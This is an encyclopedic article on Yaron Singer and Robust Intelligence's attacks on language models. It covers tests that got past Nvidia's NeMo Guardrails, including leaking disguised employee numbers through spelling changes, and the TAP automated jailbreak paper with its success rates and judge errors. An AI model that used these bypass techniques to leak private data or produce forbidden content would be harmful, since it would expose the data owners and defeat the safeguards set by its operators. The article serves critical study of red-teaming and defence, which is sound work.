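# Yaron Singer on jailbreaks and adversarial attacks against large language models

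## Who Yaron Singer is and what he has commented on

Yaron Singer is a computer scientist who co-founded Robust Intelligence, a company that sold software to protect AI systems from attacks and errors. In 2023, as its chief executive, he told the press that his staff's attacks revealed a general weakness in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He was referring to two pieces of research. His staff had found ways around NeMo Guardrails, a free safety toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia. They had also worked with researchers at Yale University to build Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an automated method in which one language model searches for requests that get past another's safeguards.

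Singer earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, worked at Google and then taught computer science at Harvard. He was on the Harvard faculty from 2013 to 2022 and went on leave to build the company, according to the university's staff listing, *Prof. Yaron Singer*. He founded it in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, who as an undergraduate got special permission to take Singer's graduate seminar, and ran it until 2024, according to Constellation Research's short biography, *Yaron Singer*.

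Cisco, the networking equipment maker, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. MergerLinks (2024), a database of company deals, dates the announcement to 26 August, while Cisco dates the purchase to October, presumably when the deal closed. The companies did not disclose the price, but Warner puts it at $400 million in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile for the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

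Singer stayed on as Cisco's vice president of AI and security. In 2025 he also began leading Foundation AI, a new Cisco research group that continues the ambitions of his old company, according to Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025). He still held the post on 29 January 2026, when SiliconANGLE published *Cisco Foundation AI debuts agentic security tools to protect autonomous AI systems* (2026).

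### What the attacks are up against

In an example from PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot into telling you how*, ChatGPT is asked how to hot-wire a car and replies that it cannot provide that information. Such a refusal could come from any of three sources, which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) identify in *Tree of Attacks*, the paper that introduced TAP.

The deepest layer is alignment training. Before release, the developer trains the model, often on human ratings of its answers, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse certain kinds of question, not a list of banned topics to check against, so it can fail to refuse when a question comes in an unfamiliar form.

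The developer, or a company using the model, also places written instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the conversation. A car-hire firm might instruct its assistant to discuss only bookings. That assistant should decline the hot-wiring question even if the underlying model would have answered it. But the instructions are just more text, which the model processes alongside whatever the user types.

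The outermost layer is the guardrail, software around the model that checks or restricts its inputs and outputs. *AI Software Manipulated into Leaking Sensitive Data*, a note on the Nvidia tests by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes guardrails as rules, filters and other mechanisms. A guardrail could block the hot-wiring question before it reached the model, or let the question through and discard the reply. Robust Intelligence called its own commercial guardrail an "AI firewall".

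Mehrotra and colleagues use "alignment" for all three layers together, which can confuse newcomers because "alignment training" covers only the first. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spend months on these protections, according to a New York Times report that The Star carried under the headline *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026).

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI system behave in a way its makers meant to prevent, such as a junk email worded to get past a spam filter. A jailbreak is an adversarial attack that gets a model to give an answer its makers trained or instructed it to refuse, such as getting ChatGPT to explain how to hot-wire a car. Security firms attack systems themselves to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Harvard Magazine's *Understanding AI Vulnerabilities*, a 2025 interview with Singer, calls this adversarial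 testing.

Many attacks require only the ability to send requests to a model, which any customer has. These black-box attacks matter because companies such as OpenAI keep the internals of their best models secret, and a black-box attack can succeed despite that secrecy. Researchers usually report a success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests for which the attack obtained the forbidden answer. With hundreds of answers to check, they often use another language model, called the judge model, to decide whether each one counts. A lenient judge inflates the success rate, so the rate means little unless the reader knows which judge was used.

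In computer security, a trust boundary is a point in a system's design where the system must check data or commands before trusting them. Suppose a company connects its chatbot to a customer database. If the database carries out every command the chatbot sends, a user who can fool the chatbot can reach the records. A better-behaved model would help somewhat, but a check between the chatbot and the database is a sounder repair because it would work even when the model misbehaves.

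### His view before ChatGPT

Singer's distrust of machine learning predates chatbots. Warner traces it to a start-up Singer ran as a graduate student, which used machine learning to work out what people should earn for posting advertisements on social media. The system kept producing wrong answers. He came to blame a very common arrangement, where one program makes a prediction and a second treats it as fact. In Google Maps, his example, a model estimates how long each stretch of road will take, and a route-finding algorithm picks the fastest path as if those estimates were the true times.

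At Harvard, Singer tried to prove how badly errors in machine-learning models could affect decisions. He described the results in *Eliminate AI failures*, an episode of the Practical AI podcast recorded at the end of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Asked whether an algorithm can make good decisions from imperfect models, his answer was "mathematically no". Infinitely small errors in a model can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. The amount of data needed to guarantee good decisions grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, roughly the number of quantities that describe each case, so it soon exceeds what any company could collect. He presented this work in talks as an inconvenient truth, and said that some of the papers took three or four years to publish.

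These statements describe the worst case, and Google Maps still gets most people home. But the worst case matters when somebody is actively looking for it, as in an adversarial attack. In the Harvard Magazine interview, Singer gave the spam filter as an example from older machine learning, where small changes to an email's text can make the filter accept it instead of marking it as junk. The sender doesn't need to understand the filter and can just keep changing words until an email gets through.

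On Practical AI, Singer argued against the obvious response, which is to train the model to withstand such tricks. He said the best known result for image classifiers was that retraining for "any sort of reasonable robustness" would cut accuracy from 98% to 37%, which no company would accept for the sake of a tiny fraction of bad inputs. He introduced the figure with "I think" but a few minutes later called it a mathematical fact. That is too strong, because it was the best result known in 2021 for one kind of model, and later work can improve on it. His engineering argument, for what he called decoupling, holds up better. The people who build software do not also write its antivirus program and firewall, and he saw no reason why AI should be different.

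Robust Intelligence sold a stress test and an AI firewall. The stress test ran a long series of awkward inputs through a customer's model to find where it broke. The firewall used the results to screen live data before it reached the model. Singer gave what he called a silly example, in which a model uses age, among other inputs, to predict whether a person will earn more than $100,000 next year. Someone mistakenly enters their birth year, 1985, instead of their age, 36. The stress tests have already shown that age has a large effect on the prediction and that ages run from about 10 to 90, so the firewall raises an alarm or replaces the number with a typical age.

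An age of 1985 is easy to catch because it falls outside the valid range for ages. A harmful request to a chatbot is made of ordinary words, so there is no such range to check it against. Singer was describing a product for models that predict prices, fraud and credit risk, and his example doesn't show whether the same design works for language models.

He was also more interested in accidents than his later reputation suggests. His two opening examples on the podcast were a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to use racial slurs within about 36 hours, and the property company Zillow, whose price predictions went wrong when the pandemic changed the housing market. He said it hardly matters to the customer whether an enemy or a pandemic broke the model, although the defences differ. When one of the hosts brought up OpenAI's language models, which had just become generally available to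 developers, Singer talked mostly about companies retraining their models automatically, and the chatbot example was the closest he came to predicting jailbreaks.

He predicted that within a few years, regulators would require outside stress tests of any AI that affects people, and hardly any company would run a model without an AI firewall. He added that the firewall didn't have to be his, though he wasn't sure anyone else made one. He also conceded that a company finds only the faults it tests for.

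NVIDIA's *Robust Intelligence CEO Yaron Singer on the AI Podcast* introduces an earlier episode of its podcast, in which Singer explained how an AI firewall wraps around a company's models and protects them through constant stress tests.

### His public statements from 2023 to 2026

- **June 2023:** Singer comments in the press on his staff's tests of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails.
- **December 2023:** He tells the press that TAP points to a safety problem across language models that nobody is dealing with.
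- **Also in 2023:** He discusses the protection of language models in a podcast interview.
- **26 August 2024:** In a statement on the sale, which MergerLinks reproduces, he says that his company's platform will become part of Cisco's security products.
- **April 2025:** At the RSAC security conference he launches Foundation AI and, as Techzine reports, argues that standard language models suit security work poorly.
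- **2025:** He tells Harvard Magazine that attackers will keep finding new weaknesses in AI and that businesses need guardrails.
- **29 January 2026:** He presents new Foundation AI security tools in a blog post, which SiliconANGLE quotes.

### His interests

Singer's company, Robust Intelligence, sold protection against the attacks he described. The *Robust Intelligence* page from Cisco Investments, Cisco's venture arm, lists the AI Firewall and automated testing as the company's platform. It also names Cisco as a customer, so Cisco was already both an investor and a client before it bought the company.

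Warner recounts that in January 2023 a consulting firm about to sign a seven-figure contract called to say that its chief executive had come back from the World Economic Forum in Davos talking about language models and now doubted that Robust Intelligence's products were still relevant. Other customers froze their spending too. Singer put Oshiba in charge of a team of two engineers, with six weeks to build a prototype firewall for language models, and within six months the whole company was working on guardrails for them. The public comments on Nvidia and TAP date from the same year, when Robust Intelligence had a stronger commercial interest in the subject because it had to persuade customers that language models were dangerous without outside protection and that it could supply that protection.

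Nvidia's toolkit was a free alternative to Robust Intelligence's firewall. Robust Intelligence's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023), the company's first post on the subject, dated 31 May, opens by saying that businesses lack confidence in their ability to protect their models and that "AI guardrails and firewalls offer a solution". It then describes the flaws in Nvidia's toolkit, though it acknowledges that Nvidia had warned users that the software wasn't ready for production. The company's commercial motive is no reason to dismiss the results, because anyone could download the toolkit and repeat the tests. But the motive does raise the questions of which products the company chose to test and whether it ever published the same sort of attack on its own firewall.

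Singer is closer still to TAP, as one of the paper's seven authors. Five of them, including Singer, gave Robust Intelligence as an affiliation. When he told the press what TAP showed about language models, he was interpreting his own experiment, so his comments can't count as independent support for it. Four of the seven, including Singer, are now at Cisco and co-wrote *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

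Singer's commercial interest changed after the sale to Cisco but did not end. Cisco says that Robust Intelligence is at the core of AI Defense, the security product it now sells, and promotes TAP on the same page. Cloud Communications' *Cisco Redefines Security for the Agentic Era with AI Defense Expansion* reports that AI Defense's live protections now connect to NeMo Guardrails, the Nvidia toolkit that Singer's staff had attacked. His employer therefore has a stake in customers using Nvidia's software alongside its own.

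Some coverage of Singer comes from sources with ties to him. Sequoia, which published Warner's profile, was his first investor. Olivia Farrar, who wrote the Harvard Magazine article, worked at Robust Intelligence between 2021 and 2022, as the magazine discloses at the end.

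## Hands-on tests of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails

### What Nvidia released

Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, on 25 April 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). It worked with other companies' models, including the one behind ChatGPT. Developers could use it to keep a chatbot on topic, catch false or offensive answers, and limit which outside programs the chatbot could connect to.

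The toolkit relies on a language model for much of its own work. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), Nvidia's paper on the toolkit, describes three steps. First, a language model sums up the user's message in a short label, such as "ask about headline numbers". Next, the software looks for a rule that the developer has written for that label and follows it, for example by politely refusing. If no rule fits, the language model chooses the next step. Finally, the language model writes the reply. If the model gives a forbidden question the wrong label, the question can get past the rule that should have stopped it.

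Jonathan Cohen, Nvidia's vice president of applied research, sounded confident in the launch announcement, *Right on Track*. He promised businesses everything they needed to make their text-generating apps safe, and said that virtually any software developer could use the toolkit without being an expert in machine learning. He waited until near the end to call good guardrails "a hard problem that will require lots of ongoing research".

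Nvidia was more careful in the documentation. It numbered the release 0.1.0, and software makers usually keep numbers below 1.0 for early releases. It included example bots but warned that they were meant to show how to build guardrails, "not as out-of-the-box safety features". Nvidia's *Security Guidelines* describe the first release as "a starting point" and the examples as "not perfect". In their October paper, Rebedea and colleagues advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone if they could avoid it, especially for safety.

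AIwire (2023) covered the launch as a practical approach to making AI systems trustworthy. Robust Intelligence complained that press coverage was presenting the library as protection for businesses despite Nvidia's warnings. The complaint was fair, although Nvidia had encouraged that impression in its own announcement.

### A jobs bot that changed the subject

Robust Intelligence's staff tested version 0.1.0 by hand and wrote up the results in two posts. They began with one of Nvidia's example bots, which ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model. It was supposed to answer questions about the US government's jobs report for April 2023 and politely decline everything else.

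The topic limits generally blocked simple attempts to change the subject, but Robust Intelligence found it "relatively easy" to lead the bot off topic. The jobs report mentions the health care sector several times, and questions about health care worked well for this. The researchers got answers about Quebec's health ministry, President George W. Bush, the Franco-Prussian War and the plots of the *Back to the Future* films. They called this "unfettered access" to the model, which overstates the result, because they also acknowledged that the bot would answer only factual questions once it was off topic.

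The labelling step probably explains the drift. Nvidia warns in its guidelines that the toolkit sometimes applies a label too broadly, and gives "ask about jobs report" as an example. A question about hospitals may be similar enough to one about hospital jobs to get through.

The researchers were more troubled by the bot's inconsistency. It could behave "dramatically differently" after a restart. In one session, it kept following a spelling instruction from two messages earlier. It once asked itself a question and answered it, and by the end of one chat it refused to answer an appropriate question about the jobs report. The researchers couldn't tell whether the guardrails, the model or both caused the problems.

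Rebedea and colleagues' account of the toolkit suggests why its guardrails can behave inconsistently. The software picks the most probable label for each message but adds some randomness when it writes the reply. The model reads earlier replies when it labels the next message, so a chance difference in one answer can change how the guardrail treats the following question. A clean result in one test session therefore doesn't guarantee the same result in the next.

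### An invented phone plan

In the next test, described in Robust Intelligence's follow-up post, the researchers adapted Nvidia's examples to build a sales assistant for an imaginary phone company with 50 plans. They first gave it the plans as a table, but none of the details in its answers came from the table. They blamed this on language models' trouble with tables and rewrote the plans as ordinary sentences.

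They then added Nvidia's fact-checking guardrail, which was meant to compare each answer with the list. The bot handled the first three questions almost perfectly, with one contradiction about data allowances. On the fourth, the guardrail let through an answer offering a "plan 55" with 30 gigabytes of data a month for 69.99. The list had no plan 55, and no plan on it included that much data or cost that much.

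Nvidia told the researchers that the model had difficulty checking a large number of facts at once. The guardrail works by asking a language model whether an answer follows from a given text, and the model must reply yes or no. Rebedea and colleagues tested this check on a set of answers, half of them faithful to their source and half subtly wrong. It judged about 80% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so it is not surprising that it missed one fabrication.

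This was also the least adversarial of the three tests. The company classed the failure as a hallucination, meaning something a model makes up, and a customer could encounter one without trying to trick the chatbot.

### Disguised employee numbers

In the test that made the news, a bot had access to a table of invented employees, each with a private identification number that stood in for a US social security number. The researchers gave the number a made-up name so that any built-in tendency to withhold social security numbers wouldn't affect the result. This tested the guardrail more cleanly, but it also removed a protection that a real system might have had.

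Nvidia supplied no guardrail for private data, so the researchers wrote their own and improved it twice:

- **A word search.** The filter looked for the made-up name of the number in the bot's reply. It worked on simple questions, but a request to change the spelling defeated it.
- **A number search.** The researchers added a search for nine-digit numbers in the usual format. The bot then gave out a number in a form that the search missed, although the number was wrong. Three of its digits belonged to another employee, and there was a mistake in the other six.
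- **A second opinion from a model.** Finally they had a language model judge whether each reply contained private numbers. It passed a reply that correctly gave the last four digits of one employee's number.

The researchers acknowledged that they were new to the product, that their guardrail "may be imperfect" and that it might not represent the best the toolkit could do. They also suspected that they had worded the question to the checking model badly. The filter that failed was one they had built with Nvidia's toolkit, and none of Nvidia's own guardrails was involved in detecting the numbers.

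### The newspaper account and Nvidia's reply

In June, the Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) brought the tests to a much wider audience, but without that distinction. It reported that a feature of Nvidia's software could be manipulated into revealing private information, and did not mention who had written the guardrail. Its example of a leak was a request to swap one letter for another. This almost certainly refers to the word search, the crudest of the three filters, because changing a letter would hide the word it searched for. Frankfurt Kurnit and The Decoder's *Researchers claim they hacked Nvidia's NeMo framework* retold the story, also without saying who had written the guardrail.

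In their posts, the researchers called the toolkit "an impressive effort" that was "moving in the right direction" but not generally ready to protect live applications. According to the newspaper, they had gone further and advised their clients to avoid it. These positions are compatible, since software can be promising and still unfit for a business to depend on. But the advice also suited their company, which had a rival product, and both posts end by offering a demonstration of its AI firewall.

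Singer told the Financial Times that "this is a hard problem [that] requires a deep knowledge expertise". Cohen had also used the words "hard problem" two months earlier, but he had said that almost any developer could add guardrails, while Singer thought it took specialists, which his company employed. The researchers' own failure to build a working filter gives Singer some support, although they were themselves specialists in AI security.

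Singer also called the findings "a cautionary tale about the pitfalls that exist". This is a modest claim, since several things went wrong and one would have been enough to justify it.

Cohen replied that the toolkit was a "starting point" and that Nvidia had released it so that others could explore, comment on and improve it. He said that Robust Intelligence had identified "additional steps" that a live application would need, which comes close to conceding the point. He added that Nvidia had received no other reports of misbehaviour, but he wouldn't say how many businesses used the toolkit, so the lack of reports may only mean that it had few users.

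After the Financial Times asked Nvidia for comment, the company told Robust Intelligence that it had fixed one of the root causes of the problems. The follow-up post also mentions one resolved issue and says Nvidia planned to address the rest in later releases. Neither account identifies which issue was fixed.

### Possible failures, unknown frequency

The posts are a case study of an early release. The researchers chose which conversations to show, and did not publish how many they held or what share went wrong. Their results show that these failures could happen, but not how often a business would have encountered them. The closest thing to a measure of effort is the newspaper's statement that the analysts took only hours to get past the restrictions.

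Rebedea and colleagues at Nvidia tested two further guardrails, one that screens requests for harmful content and one that screens replies. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of harmful requests by itself and close to 99% with both guardrails, but with both it also blocked 2% of harmless requests. Nvidia's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a later test of a newer model, using 215 interactions with a company chatbot. The system detected 75% of policy violations with no guardrails and about 99% with checks for harmful content, jailbreaks and off-topic requests. The checks added roughly half a second to each reply.

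These figures don't contradict the 2023 posts. Nvidia used fixed sets of requests, while Robust Intelligence's staff revised their requests when a guardrail blocked them. A guardrail that stops 99 out of 100 prepared requests may still fail against a person who keeps rewording the same one.

### Keeping private data away from the model

The researchers drew the broader lesson from the employee records that a company shouldn't give a chatbot private data and then rely on a filter to keep it from leaking. This argument needs other support, because three failures of a homemade filter can't show that every filter would fail.

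The argument holds up well. A filter on the bot's replies must recognise private data in any form, and the user can ask the model to convert the data into whatever form they choose. If the filter catches one form, the user can ask for another, or collect a number in fragments over many conversations. The researchers expected better models to make this problem worse. Their bot garbled one of the numbers it leaked, which happened to protect the data slightly, and a more capable model would make fewer such mistakes.

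The researchers' filters checked only replies. Screening requests too, and refusing any that asked to disguise data, might have stopped some of the leaks. But users can reword a request as easily as they can ask for a new disguise. The researchers wrote only that it "may be impossible" to stop a determined adversary, and the argument probably doesn't support a stronger claim.

A more serious difficulty is that some chatbots need private data to be useful. Robust Intelligence recommended removing either the bot's access to the data or the bot itself, which doesn't help a company that wants an assistant for payroll questions. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* offers a better solution, which puts the trust boundary at the database and lets the bot fetch a record only if the user has permission to see it. Employees can then ask about their own salaries, but the database rejects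 requests for a colleague's, so the model never receives data that it could leak in disguised form.

In the same guidelines, Nvidia tells developers to think of the model as "a web browser under the complete control of the user". Robust Intelligence acknowledged that Nvidia already discouraged the design it had tested, and wrote that even the best firewalls were the wrong tool for the job. Both companies offered filters and so had an incentive to claim that filters were enough. Their advice against depending on filters here is therefore better evidence than the leaked numbers. Nvidia still recommends checking outputs for private information as an extra precaution.

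Access checks, however, would not have kept the jobs bot on topic or stopped the sales assistant from inventing a plan.

### The toolkit by 2026

NeMo Guardrails has changed so much that the 2023 tests are a poor guide to it now. Nvidia lists detecting personal data among its functions, which fills a gap the researchers had tried to fix themselves. The toolkit can also use models that Nvidia trained to spot jailbreaks, harmful content and changes of subject. According to Nvidia, it can check the documents a chatbot retrieves and the outside tools it uses, as well as the conversation.

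NVIDIA's *Release Notes* give the current release of NeMo Guardrails as 0.24.1, still below version 1.0. Singer's staff had told clients to avoid the toolkit, but other companies have since described it favorably to businesses. Geada (2026) calls it "enterprise-ready" in *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, a post for Red Hat, the software company that helps to develop and support it. Cisco called it "a leading open-source framework" when announcing its link with Cisco's AI Defense. That link dates from version 0.18.0 in November 2025, according to the release history in GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026).

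Nvidia is still fixing basic faults in NeMo Guardrails. Before version 0.24.0, part of the software could treat a content check as passed when it had failed to read the check's result.

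## The controlled experiment: automated jailbreaks

Singer made his broadest claims about language models in December 2023, when Robust Intelligence published TAP. He told Wired's Will Knight (*A New Trick Uses AI to Jailbreak AI Models*, 2023) that the work pointed to a "systematic safety issue" that nobody was addressing. He also said his team had discovered "a systematic approach to attacking any large language model".

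Knight also gathered reactions. OpenAI thanked the researchers for sharing their findings and said it was always working to make its models safer and harder to attack without making them less useful. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University whose group had published a different attack that summer, was concerned at how easily the models broke and said there was no well-established way to prevent such attacks. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer security researcher at New York University, said companies should build their systems so that a jailbreak doesn't give anyone access to things they shouldn't have. Nvidia gave much the same advice about trust boundaries.

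Singer was wrong that nobody was looking at the problem. He could more defensibly have said that many people were looking and nobody had a fix. When The New York Times (2023) reported on the Carnegie Mellon attack in July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the newspaper that they were working on defences. That same month, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's *Jailbroken* (2023) offered an explanation of why safety training fails and showed that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 were vulnerable despite it. In October, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which TAP builds on. Dark Reading's *Researchers Use AI to Jailbreak ChatGPT, Other LLMs* (2023) described TAP as the latest of a growing number of such studies.

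His second claim is easier to test, because the TAP paper has numbers.

### Fifty requests and a judge

TAP is a black-box attack in which language models draft and screen the jailbreak attempts without human help. Mehrotra and colleagues used the same list of requests on every model and counted failures as well as successes, which the staff who tested Nvidia's toolkit by hand did not do.

The list had 50 requests for harmful material in 32 categories. PAIR's creators had picked them from a larger collection to cover a wide range of harms. For each request, TAP ran until it got a successful reply or reached a fixed limit. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The researchers ran PAIR on the same requests with the same judge.

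When Singer spoke to Wired, his team had results for six models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo), Google's PaLM-2, Meta's Llama-2-Chat-7B, and Vicuna-13B, a small model that anyone could download. The researchers later added three newer models, a second list of 123 requests, and tests with a filter around each model. They published the final version of the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. All of these models are now old, and the results don't show how well current ones resist attack.

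The table gives TAP's success rates on the 50 requests. The last two columns come from a check in which the researchers read the answers themselves.

| Model | Results added | TAP, judge model | TAP, human check | PAIR, human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2023 | 98% | 84% | 82% |
| PaLM-2 | 2023 | 98% | 70% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 90% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 2023 | 84% | 76% | 58% |
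| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 76% | 80% | 68% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 2023 | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 94% | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini Pro | 2024 | over 80% | 76% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2024 | 60% | 42% | 22% |

TAP succeeded with 90% of the requests to GPT-4, according to the judge, compared with 60% for PAIR, and with 94% of the requests to GPT-4o, compared with 78%. It also needed fewer messages, about 29 per request to GPT-4. Sending fewer messages helps an attacker because a company can watch for bursts of similar ones.

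Fifty requests is a small sample. The 90% rate for GPT-4 means 45 successes. If the 50 requests were a random draw from all the harmful requests someone might make, the true rate would probably lie between 79% and 96% (a 95% confidence interval). The 4% rate for Llama-2 means two successes, with an interval of about 1% to 13%. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama-2 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, but GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo differ by only three requests, which may be due to chance.

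The requests weren't a random sample, though, and the intervals don't account for that. The second list helps a little, because the researchers compiled it after finishing their other tests and so couldn't have tuned TAP to it. The results were similar: 89% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-4-Turbo and 6% for Llama-2. This is good evidence that TAP wasn't over-fitted to the original 50 requests. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of request, because the researchers wrote the second list with the same uncensored language model as the first and kept to the same categories. They didn't have the resources to test GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus on it.

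### How far to trust the judge

In this experiment, GPT-4 scored each attempt, and its scores both guided the search and determined the final success rate. This is a problem because a search that stops at the first answer GPT-4 rates as a successful jailbreak will sometimes stop at one that GPT-4 has rated wrongly.

Mehrotra and colleagues checked for this by labelling the answers themselves with the scheme from *Jailbroken*. They hid which method had produced each answer and, for the six original models, which model had written it. They estimated the judge's false-positive rate at 13%, meaning it passed some answers that a person would reject, and its false-negative rate at zero.

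The zero seems inconsistent with the paper's table. People counted 40 successes against GPT-3.5, while the judge counted 38. For PAIR against GPT-4-Turbo, people counted 29 and the judge counted 22. Unless the two counts cover different answers, the judge must have missed some real jailbreaks.

The human check lowers most of TAP's success rates, including from 98% to 70% on PaLM-2, from 90% to 74% on GPT-4 and from 60% to 42% on Claude 3 Opus. These lower figures may slightly understate what TAP can do, since a search that stopped at a false success might have found a real one if it had continued. But they are the better estimate of what the method achieved as the researchers ran it.

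TAP's lead over PAIR also shrinks in the human count. On GPT-4-Turbo it falls from 40 percentage points by the judge's count to 18 by the human count. On GPT-4 it falls from 30 points to 14 (seven requests), and the confidence intervals for the two methods overlap. TAP still did better than PAIR on all nine models in the human check, so it is probably the stronger attack, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

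The models were still vulnerable to these attacks. A person reading the answers would judge that TAP had jailbroken GPT-4 on 37 of 50 requests, and PAIR had already succeeded on 30.

A success rate also doesn't measure how much harm an answer could do. In one success that the researchers show, the goal was to defame someone, and GPT-4 wrote an angry letter about an unnamed politician. In another, PaLM-2 wrote a fake news story about the government hiding aliens, meant to cause panic. Other answers were worse, such as GPT-4-Turbo's list of ways to stalk somebody through their phone. The researchers also cut off each reply after about a hundred words, so the judge was often rating only the opening of an answer. They measured whether a model's refusals held, which is the right thing to measure for Singer's purposes, but not whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

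Robust Intelligence announced TAP in a post, *Using AI to Automatically Jailbreak GPT-4 and Other LLMs* (2023), whose first two findings are that small models without safety training can jailbreak the latest large ones, and that doing so is cheap. A small model did write the attempts, but GPT-4 acted as the judge and chose among them. When the researchers used the weaker GPT-3.5 as the judge instead, the success rate against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to about 4%, because GPT-3.5 often ended the attack early by wrongly marking an attempt as successful. A small model that Meta had trained to recognise harmful content did better as the judge, at 26%. The small model that wrote the attempts therefore needed help from one of the best models of its day to reach 84%, and the count of about 29 messages leaves out everything the attack sent to the judge. The attack was still cheap, since anyone could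 pay to use GPT-4.

### "Any large language model"

Taken literally, Singer's phrase means only that anyone can try the attack, and TAP can be tried on any model that accepts messages. But readers of Wired would have understood him to mean that TAP works on any model, which his team's own results already contradicted. TAP got two answers out of 50 from Llama-2-Chat-7B, and PAIR got none.

The company was even less careful. It said that TAP could induce Llama-2, as well as GPT-4, to produce "hundreds of toxic, harmful, and otherwise unsafe responses", and suggested that the vulnerability was "universal across LLM technology".

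The result for Llama-2 surprised Mehrotra and colleagues. When they tried some requests by hand, Llama-2 refused every one that asked for harmful information, even when that meant ignoring other instructions in the message. Meta seems to have trained it to put refusal first. A model that refuses so readily might also refuse harmless requests, but the experiment didn't test any.

Llama-2 was still vulnerable to the Carnegie Mellon attack, which uses a model's internals to search for text that will break it. That attack succeeded with 54% of the same requests but needed about 256,000 queries per request, while TAP stopped after an average of 66 on Llama-2. The researchers took the Carnegie Mellon figures from the PAIR paper and didn't rerun the attack. An attack that needs a model's internals is usually less of a worry, but Meta had published Llama-2's for anyone to download. Resistance to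 one attack is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, and a developer who had tested Llama-2 only with TAP and PAIR would have badly misjudged its safety.

So Singer's claim fails for his own method, but a weaker version holds. For each of the six models his team had tested by then, at least one known attack succeeded on more than half of the requests. None of the six is therefore a counterexample, though this doesn't prove that the problem is universal.

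Another of the paper's experiments better shows how much the models had in common. The researchers took wordings that had worked on one model and tried them unchanged on others. GPT-4-Turbo fell to 64% of the wordings that had broken GPT-4, and PaLM-2 to 27%. Wordings that had worked on Vicuna did less well, with only 14% breaking GPT-4, and none of the transferred wordings broke Llama-2. The scoring was generous, because the judge graded each answer ten times and counted a single pass as a success. The models shared some weaknesses, particularly when they came from the same company, but TAP usually had to find new wordings for each one. It could do that because its search is automatic, which is perhaps what Singer meant by "systematic".

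### Are more capable models easier to break?

A third finding in Robust Intelligence's post was that "more capable LLMs are easier to break." This is alarming because it implies that the problem will grow as models improve. A plausible explanation is that a more capable model can follow more complicated instructions, so there are more ways to put a harmful request to it, and safety training may not cover them all. *Jailbroken* calls this kind of failure, in which a model's abilities extend to areas that its safety training does not, "mismatched generalization."

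The results don't support this claim. Vicuna, which the researchers also used to write the attempts, was one of the weakest models in the experiment. The attempts succeeded against it on 98% of the requests, as many as for PaLM-2 and more than for GPT-4. The case for the claim rests mainly on Llama-2, which was small and hard to break. But Vicuna was also small, and by the human count it was the easiest to break of the six models tested in 2023. The obvious difference between Vicuna and Llama-2 is how their makers trained them to refuse requests.

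Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 keeps the developer the same, but the results don't clearly support the company. GPT-4, the stronger model, was jailbroken more often than GPT-3.5 by the judge's count (90% compared with 76%) but less often by the human count (74% compared with 80%). With 50 requests, neither gap is large enough to mean much.

The 2024 results made the claim look weaker. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o were both among the most capable models available when the researchers tested them. Claude 3 Opus was harder to break than any other model except Llama-2, but GPT-4o was one of the easiest. In the paper's first version, Mehrotra and colleagues had made the same claim as the company, and had also offered Llama-2's persistent refusals as a possible explanation of the pattern. They were right to drop the claim from the main text of the final version, and the refusals were the better explanation.

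### With a filter around the model

These results are all for models without an outside guardrail, and most businesses would add one. In 2024 the researchers therefore repeated the test with Llama Guard, the small Meta model they had also tried as the judge. It checked each reply before the reply reached TAP and replaced any it classed as harmful with a refusal.

TAP's success rate on 50 requests fell from 90% to 84% for GPT-4 and from 60% to 44% for Claude 3 Opus. It still needed fewer than 50 messages per request on average. Unlike the fixed lists in Nvidia's guardrail tests, TAP rewords a request and tries again when the filter blocks a reply.

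The true rates are probably lower, because a filter removes the most plainly harmful replies first and leaves a larger share of borderline cases, which the judge is most likely to get wrong. The human check covered only the unfiltered models. But the error would have to be enormous for the filter to have succeeded, given a measured rate of 84%. Llama Guard was the same general kind of safeguard as the AI firewall that Singer's company was selling.

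### Limits and the decision to publish

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Requests that differ from those on their two lists might give different results. They tested only requests for harmful material, not attempts to extract private data or biased answers, so their TAP results aren't direct evidence about the leak of employee records in the Nvidia tests. Each attack had to work in a single message, although a real attacker could spread a request over a conversation. The researchers couldn't control every setting of models hosted by other companies, or stop those companies from changing the models. Their results for PAIR differ from those its creators reported two months earlier, and the researchers suspect that changes to the models are part of the reason.

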